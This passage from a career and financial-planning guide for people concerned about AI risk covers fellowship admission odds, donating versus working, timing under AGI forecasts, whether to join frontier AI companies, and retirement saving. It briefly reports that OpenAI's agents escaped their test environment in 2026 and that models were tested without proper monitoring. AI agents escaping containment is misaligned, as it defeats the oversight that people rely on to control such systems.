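Employers in technical research currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect that within two years, as AI does more of the routine work, they will place more value on people who can open up new lines of research. They also said that junior engineers tend to accept poor code from AI tools, while experienced ones spot it and correct it. A newcomer who spends years learning to run standard experiments could find that AI runs them by then. These were impressions from a few dozen people, and MATS had not checked how well its similar predictions from 2024 held up.

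Policy work needs different people. According to the same interviews, many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. People mostly learn this by working in government. Those who do well in policy can also deal with opponents, accept partial victories and put up with slow procedures. A civil servant who knows little about machine learning may be closer to a useful policy job than a machine learning engineer who has never met a legislator.

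Operations staff run the organisations by managing people, keeping accounts, hiring and finding offices. Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast that many employers named operations when his organisation surveyed them about their biggest shortages, and that people from almost any business might have the skills. He also said communications was a huge shortage, and that the field needs lawyers, economists, historians and engineers who can work on biosecurity.

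People often rule themselves out because AI doesn't interest them. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who wanted to stay in philosophy but tried evidence-based policy, then moved into AI policy and came to lead the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He says she now finds the work very interesting. One success can't show how often this happens, but it's a fair reason to try a subject for a few months before deciding it is dull.

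Protest is the easiest role for a newcomer to take up, because it has no selection process. Todd thinks the world will at some point need a strategic pause in AI development, even if only for a year or two, and that companies may well not pause by themselves. Governments would then have to make them, and governments respond to voters. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, had about 20 full-time posts in the 2025 tally and relies mainly on volunteers. A few people have gone much further. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London, but neither company stopped its work.

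There is little evidence about what these protests achieve. The movement is still small enough for one more organiser to make a visible difference, which is no longer true of climate marches. A lawful demonstration takes an afternoon. Blocking an office door can lead to arrest, as it has for members of Stop AI, and a criminal record can later prevent someone from getting a visa or a security clearance. Anyone who might want a government job has reason to decide whether they prefer that or illegal protest before they break the law.

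### Getting in, and failing to

Todd says that people without a background in AI can move into this work within months. He suggests they start with a short course on the field's main problems, organisations and disagreements. They then pick a broad type of work, talk to as many people in it as possible, and ask what they would need to do in the next three months to be the best candidate for a particular job. After that they apply widely for jobs and fellowships, and use any spare time to produce something they can show an employer. He adds that many of the jobs are very competitive.

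The fellowships are the main way into this work, and MATS publishes the most detailed admissions figures. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records that 2,203 people applied to the summer 2026 programme and 126 received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows in the table overlap.

| Track | Applied | Offered a place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
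| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |

At MATS, at least, the policy track was harder to enter than the main technical one, so policy isn't necessarily the easier way in for people who aren't technical. The programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2025, MATS reported a rate of 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Other fellowships typically accept between 1% and 5%.

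These percentages are averages. A few applicants have a good chance at every programme, and many have almost none at any. Ten applications with a 5% chance each would give someone a 40% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent, but the programmes look for similar things, so someone rejected by six of them is probably less likely than average to get into the seventh.

Applying also takes time, and the best candidates spend the most because they go through more stages. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a successful application to Astra, a fellowship run by the research centre Constellation, that took 17.5 hours. Two tests, a research assessment and an interview took up most of that time. The first form took three hours, so an applicant rejected at that stage would lose about an evening.

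People who get into these programmes mostly stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. More than 40% of the first group of Anthropic fellows joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*. These programmes reject more than nine in ten applicants, and the people they choose might have found such jobs anyway, so the figures don't show how much the training helped. MATS also warns that the alumni who answered its survey were largely the engaged and successful ones. They most often said that research skill (32 people) and a stronger CV (30) had helped them, ahead of professional connections (24).

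Finishing a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job either. These programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the number of full-time posts in the 2025 tally. The field has grown since then, and some fellows go back to university or join companies outside the tally, but the number of posts would have to grow very quickly for every fellow to get one.

Nobody seems to have published figures on what happens to rejected applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) collects rejection letters from more than twenty programmes. Nearly all advise people to apply again, and almost half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses that many of these applicants have already taken. The post points out that most programmes send everyone the same letter, although some applicants narrowly missed a place, others need more training, others chose the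 wrong track and some would probably never suit the work. Someone who reached the last round should probably try again, but someone rejected at the first stage by five programmes needs a different plan.

Some applicants fail for reasons that are easy to fix. A three-day workshop for experienced professionals received more than 700 applications for its first session. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob writes that most unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed what the field considers important. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Applications written by AI consistently did worse. Jacob also points readers to free career advice and to BlueDot's grants, which help with living costs during a career change.

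Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, whether in a start-up, in government or on a different cause, or contribute from their current job. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) mentions his "ABZ" method for planning under uncertainty, which consists of a preferred plan, some nearby alternatives and a fallback the person could live with. The fallback matters more than usual in AI safety work, since most applicants will need it.

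### Giving money instead of moving

Donating is the most obvious way to help without moving. Todd finds it odd that many people who consider AI the most pressing problem give their money elsewhere, often to malaria charities. He accepts that one cause may need workers more and another money more, but thinks the difference would have to be extreme to justify working on one and giving to the other. As an example of what money can do, he cites METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR told him it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. Extra money would help it buy computing power and hire people who could earn far more at AI companies.

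In the MATS interviews, employers said they lacked supervisors even when they had funds. Money can raise salaries, but it can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience. It can partly solve METR's hiring problem, because the people METR wants already exist and work elsewhere. A donation will help less at an organisation whose only problem is a lack of supervisors for its junior staff.

Someone on an ordinary salary does more by working on AI risk than by donating, if they can get a job in the field and do it well. If a post costs $200,000 a year with overheads and computing power, a $10,000 donation pays for a twentieth of it. People who earn several times as much as a safety researcher, or who would be poor at the work, may do more by donating. Donating also needs no one's approval, and donors can stop if they change their minds.

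Funding in the field is growing very fast. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025 and was likely to give $1 billion in 2026, according to Manifund, a platform for small grants. Manifund's table of funders totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The forecasts are rough, because *AI safety funder bulletin* takes some of them from job advertisements and made one by doubling a half-year total. The totals also include some money twice, when one funder gives to another.

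This growth is the main argument for giving now. If doubling total funding halves the good each dollar does, a dollar given in 2025 did more than three times as much good as one given in 2026. Funding may keep growing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If this doubled the field's income by 2028, a donor who waited until then would need to double their money to do as much good. Short timelines strengthen the argument, since a catastrophe could happen before a delayed donation is made.

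On the other hand, a donor who waits will know more. A fast-growing field produces many projects in its early years, and it is hard to tell which are good. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide choose where most of this money goes, and a sudden increase could easily exceed what they can evaluate well. The forecast that others will give more later also depends on AI companies keeping their value. If their shares collapsed, many promised donations would shrink or vanish, and savings held outside the industry would become much more valuable to the field. A donor could reasonably give most of their planned total now and keep some in case that happens. That seems better than holding all of it for a perfect opportunity, because it is easy to keep waiting for one indefinitely.

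### When to move

Todd describes three scenarios for the timing of AGI. In the fastest, people at the frontier companies are right that AI will be able to do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2030, or even in 2028 or 2029. In a slower one, they have underestimated the obstacles, growth in computing power slows, and AI that can do AI research arrives in the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing gains, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, summarises the range as AGI by 2029 to a plateau of decades.

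Todd takes the fast scenario seriously because some of the forecasters he trusts most told him in February 2026 that there was a 10% chance of automated AI research within the year. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. People who hear such figures often conclude that they should act as if the fast scenario were certain. They reason that work matters most when the world is least prepared, and that they could do something else if AGI turned out to be further off.

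His objection is that many people can do almost nothing in the fast scenario. A student who has just started university might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. So the graduate may do more good by preparing for the slower scenario, even at the risk of being too late. The senior official already has influence and gains little from more preparation, so can concentrate on the next few years. Todd generally advises younger people to plan for dates somewhat later than the earliest plausible ones, but he still wants them to feel more urgency than people did ten years ago.

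Suppose a person who starts work now produces one unit of useful work a year until AGI arrives, after which further work doesn't count. If they train for three years first, they produce nothing in that time and two units a year afterwards. Both options yield six units if AGI arrives in six years. The person thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives in four years, a 35% chance that it arrives in ten and a 25% chance that it arrives in twenty-five.

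| AGI arrives in | Probability | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40% | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 35% | 10 | 14 |
| 25 years | 25% | 25 | 44 |
| Weighted average | | 11.35 | 16.7 |

Training comes out well ahead, even though AGI in four years is the most likely single case. Weighting that case more heavily would reverse the result only if work done in it counted about 7.7 times as much as work done in the others. Todd's argument that the fast case is the most neglected supports giving it some extra weight, but 7.7 times is a lot.

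The 25-year case accounts for 4.75 of the 5.35 units by which training leads. Someone who assigned a probability of 80% to the four-year case, 15% to the ten-year case and 5% to the 25-year case would find the two options almost equal. With the original probabilities, training would still come out ahead if it made later work 36% more useful instead of doubling its usefulness.

Two other assumptions are more doubtful, and both favour training. One is that a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens. If growth in the field makes each year's work worth about 13% less than the year before, the options tie. The technical side has grown by about 21% a year. If an extra person's value fell in proportion, by about 17% a year, starting now would be better, at 4.4 against 3.7 for training, though growth at that rate is unlikely to last for 25 years.

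The example also assumes that the person who starts now never gets better at the job. If they instead learn by working and reach two units a year after six years, they match the trained person in the ten-year and twenty-five-year cases and beat them in the four-year case. They should then start now whatever the probabilities. The choice therefore depends mostly on the job on offer. A job with a good supervisor is itself training, and anyone offered one should usually take it. Three years of training make more sense for someone whose alternative is a job that teaches little, or no job in the field.

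Todd's figure for the senior official implies about the same rate of improvement as the example, since ability that doubles every three years grows about tenfold in ten. But spending ten years building ability is a much larger bet on the date, so people who take that route should prefer jobs in which they can be somewhat useful along the way, as the official could.

Some students have decided not to wait for a degree. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, had left permanently because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, told Forbes that if AI is about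 to automate someone's career, each year they spend in college is one less year of that career.

Blair gave up a degree that she would probably have finished in 2027. That may be a small loss for work in AI safety, because employers told MATS that they trust a strong reference from a researcher they know more than credentials. It could be a large loss outside the field, since many government jobs require a degree, as do many of the ordinary jobs she might want in a normal future. Under the example's probabilities, a student with two years left and a job offer should stay only if the degree would make all their later work at least 21% more useful. With one year left, the threshold is about 10%, a much more plausible gain.

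That calculation counts only the work and leaves out the degree's value to the student as insurance. It also assumes the student has a job offer. Blair and Kaufman both went to jobs in the field, but a student who leaves in order to start applying gives up the same degree for a chance at a fellowship that rejects more than nine applicants in ten. A student who wants to find out whether they are good at the work can do a summer fellowship or, at many American universities, take a year's leave, and still go back to finish the degree if it goes badly.

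## Joining, staying at or leaving a company that builds frontier AI

Many AI safety jobs are at frontier companies, so people who fear the technology often work for the companies building it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls this an important option whose impact is hard to assess. An earlier version that 80,000 Hours posted on a forum warned that some roles could do substantial harm. Candidates have to judge whether their work would reduce the risk more than it increased it, and whether they would notice if that changed, since their salary would give them a reason not to.

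### Access to the models

Safety researchers need to study the models they want to make safe, and usually only the companies that build the newest models have access to them. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports a comparison between AI and a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't really test without going to space. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a company's safety team, adds that insiders learn how AI development and its internal politics work, so they can better predict what comes next.

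Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly writing about catastrophic risk from AI, gave a similar reason for moving to Anthropic in November 2025. He explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he went to help write the document that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should behave. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out.

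Outside evaluators can now see some of what employees see. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of the nonprofit METR "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. However, Anthropic told its staff not to discuss the internal designs of its models, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Even with these limits, an evaluator may do nearly as well at METR as at a company, but someone who wants to change how a company trains its next model probably has to work there.

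### Speeding up the race

The main objection to working at a frontier AI company is that even safety work can make AI more powerful sooner. Paul Christiano and other researchers developed a method of training models on human judgements, partly so that the models would do what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the current AI race.

A rough calculation shows how much one person's decision could matter. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that 1,386 people who had signed a petition made up 8–10% of all frontier company staff. That implies a total of about 15,000 people. If they all contribute equally to progress, one person's year of work brings future AI forward by about 35 minutes. If an extra year to prepare would lower the risk of extinction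 by one percentage point, a number invented for illustration, losing 35 minutes would lead to about 5,300 more deaths in expectation.

In the previous section's example, an average year of safety work saves 2,000 lives. On these assumptions, a safety researcher does net harm if their work speeds up AI more than about three-eighths as much as an average employee's does. If an extra year lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the number of deaths from an average employee's speedup of AI falls to about 530, and a safety researcher who speeds up AI by the same amount still does net good. The 15,000 employees include lawyers and salespeople, so a researcher's share of the acceleration is probably larger than average.

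The answer depends heavily on how valuable a year's delay is. People who think safety requires years of theory, or a treaty, value delay highly. People who think researchers learn mainly by experimenting on each new model value it less, because a delay would also postpone much of that learning.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because he thinks someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He names Evan Hubinger as one of the people whose work at Anthropic seems right to him.

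### Who would otherwise take the post

Candidates often argue that someone less careful would take the job if they refused it. The argument has some force, but people tend to apply it only to the harm. If a company would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer, accepting the job hardly speeds up the race. As the previous section showed, the same reasoning also reduces the good that a safety researcher does. The effect of taking a job depends on how differently the two people would behave in it, and that depends on how much the job lets its holder decide. An engineer who makes training code run faster will do much the same work whether or not he worries about extinction, but a person who decides whether a model has passed its safety tests has far more room to act on that worry.

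Companies use the same argument about one another. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon's resignation post, in which he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If every company reasons this way, all of them can go faster than any of them wants to, even if each is right about its rivals. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

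A different worry is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. They may come to think alike, or hesitate to criticise a company where their friends work. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem and that his decision adds to it.

### Influence from inside

In late July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, according to the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

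The letter may have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation were also pushing in that direction. The letter's signatories didn't have to leave their jobs or ask their own employer to stop first. But asking the government to act makes sense, because the companies fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break competition law.

Carlsmith also argues that insiders can help restrain AI development, because companies are well placed to share credible evidence of danger and to support regulation. He is responding to people who think restraint is the priority and that outsiders do it best.

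Other evidence is less encouraging. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and added no safeguards, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety systems team, said the company kept publishing warnings while it trained and released the models it was warning about. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports both his criticism and OpenAI's answer that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

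Later in the year OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The three dispute this, and say they had warned colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but all three lost whatever influence they had at the company when they were dismissed. Mowshowitz expects the remaining staff to speak less freely.

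Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still thinks that staff pressure works well for the modest effort people have put into it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he says that companies fear their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep good people. If so, an employee's influence partly depends on being able to leave, because a manager can more safely ignore someone who needs next year's shares to pay the mortgage.

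### Safety, policy, product and pretraining roles

Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, before further training shapes its behaviour. People who work on it directly increase what models can do and usually have little say over how the company uses them. Someone who joins to reduce the risk therefore needs a good reason for choosing this work. A definite plan to take the expertise into government would be one, but a general expectation of having influence later is too vague to test.

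Safety jobs vary more than their titles suggest. One team might study whether models deceive their testers, while another makes a chatbot polite enough for business customers. A candidate can ask which releases the team delayed in the past year and what happened when its leader disagreed with the product side. Carlsmith examined his own work on instructions for models in this way. He grants that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would help little. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because badly written instructions could lead even an obedient model to disaster.

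Policy staff can argue for good laws, but in public they speak for their employer. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could have halted the training of a model only by proving to one federal court that the risk was imminent, and the order would have expired after 45 days. Someone who had joined Anthropic to win strong regulation might have had to defend that text. They might also have improved it before it leaked, but outsiders would struggle to see that influence, and insiders could easily exaggerate it.

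Product staff build and sell the company's products, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. Someone whose main worry is extinction should judge a product job as ordinary commercial work for a company that may be doing harm. It can still be a reasonable job, but it isn't safety work just because the employer also has a safety team.

### Pay, shares and drift

Frontier companies pay partly in equity, or company shares, which employees earn in stages through a process called vesting. Suppose an employee has $1.2 million in company shares and $300,000 in other savings. A pause in AI development that halved the share price would cost her $600,000, or 40% of everything she owns. She may still support a pause, but she has a strong financial incentive to favor the arguments against it. This incentive is unusually strong now because OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public.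 Axios reports that the sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

Money doesn't stop people at frontier AI companies from admitting the danger, though it may affect what they do about it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), and senior employees usually own the most shares.

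Critics outside the companies have incentives too. Nonprofits that warn of extinction raise money from people who fear it, and a researcher who enjoys theory may find it convenient to think the companies' experiments are useless. David Krueger of Evitable says he turned down lucrative company work, which is a good reason to believe he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

People's attitudes can also drift without anyone bribing or persuading them. When Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, the job felt to him much like other mathematical research, and he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the time he left Anthropic, he was frightened of the models it was about to train, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese site that summarised New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of frontier companies. Departures add to the drift by changing who remains.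 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of its staff who once focused on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025). A newcomer who looks to colleagues to judge how worried to be will then find them calmer, even if the danger has grown.

### Kokotajlo, Coxon and the people who stayed

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, after losing confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although he has said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Once the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his. That June he helped organise an open letter calling for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Several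 current employees signed it anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, since staff must stay six months before any vest. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, notes that he still holds shares in OpenAI. He kept a financial stake in the industry, though his post accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

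Jacob Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He left because he expected competitive pressure to make the company cut corners, and because models were getting harder to monitor. He wanted companies to coordinate and suggested that a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

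Hubinger agreed with Coxon's warning and stayed. He wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, aligned with human wishes, and isn't clearly on track to find one. That could be a reason to stay, since the head of an alignment team is one of the few people who might produce a plan. Coxon argues that trying to solve alignment in a hurry would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better path. They could settle much of this disagreement by agreeing on whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did.

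Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Christiano joined OpenAI's board while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A board seat can give someone authority over a company without a job building its models, but very few people will be offered one.

A public resignation does not reliably influence events. *Fortune* counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable safety-related exit or mass statement since 2023, and the earlier ones got much less attention. Anyone planning to resign publicly should expect a few days of interest from people already in the field, and should want to leave even if that is all they get.

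### Conditions for leaving

A person is best placed to set conditions for leaving before they join, when they have no shares, no team to let down and no reputation inside the company. Neel Nanda's rule, to leave if he stops believing that his work lowers the risk, is a good principle, but the person who decides whether it applies is also the person who would lose the job. Conditions that someone else could check are harder to explain away. For example, a new safety researcher might write that they will leave if:

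- the company trains or releases a model without the safeguards that its own policy required on the day they joined;
- a manager tells them to hide or soften a safety finding, and that manager's superior supports the order;
- more than half of their work over six months has gone into making models more capable or easier to sell;
- after eighteen months they can't name one decision that their work changed.

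Companies can rewrite their policies, so the employee should save a copy of the published version on the first day. An example of a clear external event is the deal Google DeepMind signed with the Pentagon, which NDTV says permitted "killer drones". Alex Turner left the company after it. None of the four conditions would have made Coxon leave, because he hadn't seen his employer break a rule. People who share his worry also need a condition about the future, such as leaving if the company is about to train a model that could improve itself without human help and has no tested way to monitor it.

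They also need to be able to afford to leave. A household that spends $8,000 a month needs $96,000 outside the company's shares to live for a year without pay, and one that spends $16,000 a month needs twice as much. A nonprofit job that pays $150,000 might bring in a little under $9,000 a month after tax, which would cover the first household's spending but not the second's. The second household could live on its savings for a year while looking for work, but it would then need another very high salary. Carlsmith plans to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he can comfortably leave Anthropic and accept a fall in the value of its shares and of the AI industry more broadly. Shares in other AI companies, which a later section discusses as an investment, would not protect him from an industry-wide fall.

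There is always another vesting date coming, so it's better for employees to decide in advance that once a condition for leaving is met, they will leave by a fixed date, perhaps within 60 days, whatever is about to vest. Suppose $50,000 in shares vests every three months. Staying for the next batch will seem sensible each time, and after two years the employee will have earned $400,000 in shares and worked on several more models.

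Before signing an offer, a candidate should ask to see the agreement the company gives to people who leave. They should check whether they could lose vested shares by refusing to sign it, whether former staff can sell shares on the same terms as current staff, and whether the agreement forbids them to criticise the company or even to say that the agreement exists. *Huxiu* reports that companies may still tie vested shares to a non-disparagement promise. The candidate's own lawyer can read the terms in an hour or two, for a fee that is small compared with what the candidate could lose.

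Carlsmith also settled in advance what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but otherwise he can write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wants, he would consider that a strong reason to leave. He published his doubts about the company as he joined, so that people would not take his move as a full endorsement.

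Finally, someone outside the company should review the decision about once a year and after any major incident. The reviewer should have no shares in an AI company, know enough to ask awkward questions, and not already believe that everyone should quit. They need the written conditions and an honest account of the year, but no company secrets. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over contact with an outside researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones during its investigation. An employee who thinks they may have to report something confidential should take legal advice first. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes an organisation of the same name that supports insiders in that position.

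### How self-deception shows

The clearest sign of rationalization is that the reasons change while the decision stays the same. An employee joins to do safety research, moves to a product team because it has more influence, then stays because a rival would be worse. Each reason may be sound, but an employee who would have stayed regardless isn't using any of them to decide. Employees can also keep postponing their departure. They plan to leave if the company builds a certain model, decide when it arrives that it is fine, or at least not bad enough, and move the limit to the next one. Much of the reviewer's value comes from how embarrassing it is to read them the original conditions after doing this.

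A second sign is a growing gap between what someone says in private and in public. Coxon wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, while he hears the same people express fear privately. Some caution is normal in any job, and staff can't publish confidential information. But an employee who tells friends that the next model terrifies them, then tells a conference that the company has it under control, should ask which statement they believe.

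People can also rely on fear of competitors instead of evidence. Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Employees can test this by asking what a rival would have to do for them to feel less need to race. If nothing the rival did would make a difference, the rival isn't the real reason they feel that need.

People who leave can also fool themselves. Someone exhausted by a bad manager may prefer to think they are resigning over the risk of human extinction, and someone who has always disliked these companies may never have asked what an insider could achieve. The written conditions help here too. If none of them has been met but the urge to leave is strong, a few weeks' leave or a move to another team can show, without a resignation, whether the problem is the company or the job.

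## How much to save for retirement

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether the danger had changed how they saved. The table is based on accounts of their answers in Mint and in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη* (2026), a longer article in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα.

| | Estimate | Time span | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|---|
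| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9%, extinction, unless humanity changes course | 100 years | Pays in the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70%, catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, mostly the next 2 to 20 years | Plans largely as he would have anyway |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50%, extinction | Possibly five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50%, extinction | Ten years | Has paid in nothing for about a decade |
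| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15%, catastrophe or extinction | Several decades, with 5% in the next few years | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | No figure for extinction; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely without precautions | Five years | Has changed nothing |

Business Insider noted that the six don't represent AI researchers in general and that their choices aren't recommendations. Yampolskiy, who has the highest risk estimate, saves as much as he can. He says that even a 99.9% risk leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, in which case he would rather not be poor. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has his Google 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, but thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left.

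Yampolskiy's and Soares's estimates of the risk are closer than they look. If Yampolskiy's risk is spread evenly across the century, it comes to 6.7% a year, or about 50% per decade, and Soares's is the same or a little higher. On either estimate, someone twenty years from retirement has roughly a 25% chance of reaching it. Neither man claims that the risk is spread evenly, and Yampolskiy may expect most of it soon, but the estimates alone don't explain why one saves the maximum and the other saves nothing.

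### Dividing income between now and later

In a simple economic model, a person divides a fixed sum between two periods of equal length, the present and retirement, with no interest and no other income. Let s be the chance that they will be alive at retirement and money will still matter. A dollar they spend now certainly does them some good, while a dollar they save does so only with probability s.

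A dollar does more good when the person spending it is poorer. The model represents this with a number, γ (gamma), which measures how strongly someone dislikes being poor. One more dollar is worth c^−γ to a person spending c. If their spending halves, the next dollar becomes twice as valuable when γ is 1 and eight times as valuable when γ is 3. Economists' estimates of γ vary widely, though many lie between 1 and 4.

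The best plan is the one in which moving a dollar from one period to the other would no longer help. That happens when present spending^−γ = s × later spending^−γ, which rearranges to:

- later spending ÷ present spending = s^(1/γ)

The table shows the share of income this person saves. The 50% share at s = 1 is unusually high only because, in the model, retirement lasts as long as working life and savings earn no return. The last two columns therefore apply the same formula to someone who would save 15% of their income without AI risk.

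| s | Model, γ = 1 | Model, γ = 3 | 15% saver, γ = 1 | 15% saver, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 46% | 49% | 13% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.02% | 2% |

At Gleave's 15%, the risk hardly changes how much to save, whatever the value of γ. At 50%, someone with a γ of 1 cuts their saving almost in half, while someone with a γ of 3 cuts it much less. So two people who agree completely about AI can differ by several percentage points in the share of income they save, because one of them minds poverty more.

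Yampolskiy's remark about not wanting to be poor is about γ. In the bottom row, a person with a γ of 3 plans to live in retirement on a tenth of their present spending. An extra dollar would then be worth a thousand times as much to them as it is now, which exactly offsets the one-in-a-thousand chance of being there to spend it. But 0.1% is his estimate of the chance of surviving a whole century. If the risk is spread evenly over that century, his s for a retirement twenty years away is about 0.25. With that s and a γ of 3, someone who would otherwise save 15% would still save 10%.

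Age therefore matters as much as p(doom). If the risk is 50% per decade, a 55-year-old has a one-in-two chance of reaching 65, and a 35-year-old has a one-in-eight chance. With a risk aversion (γ) of 3, the 55-year-old should cut a 15% savings rate to about 12%, and the 35-year-old should cut it to about 8%.

### What the model leaves out

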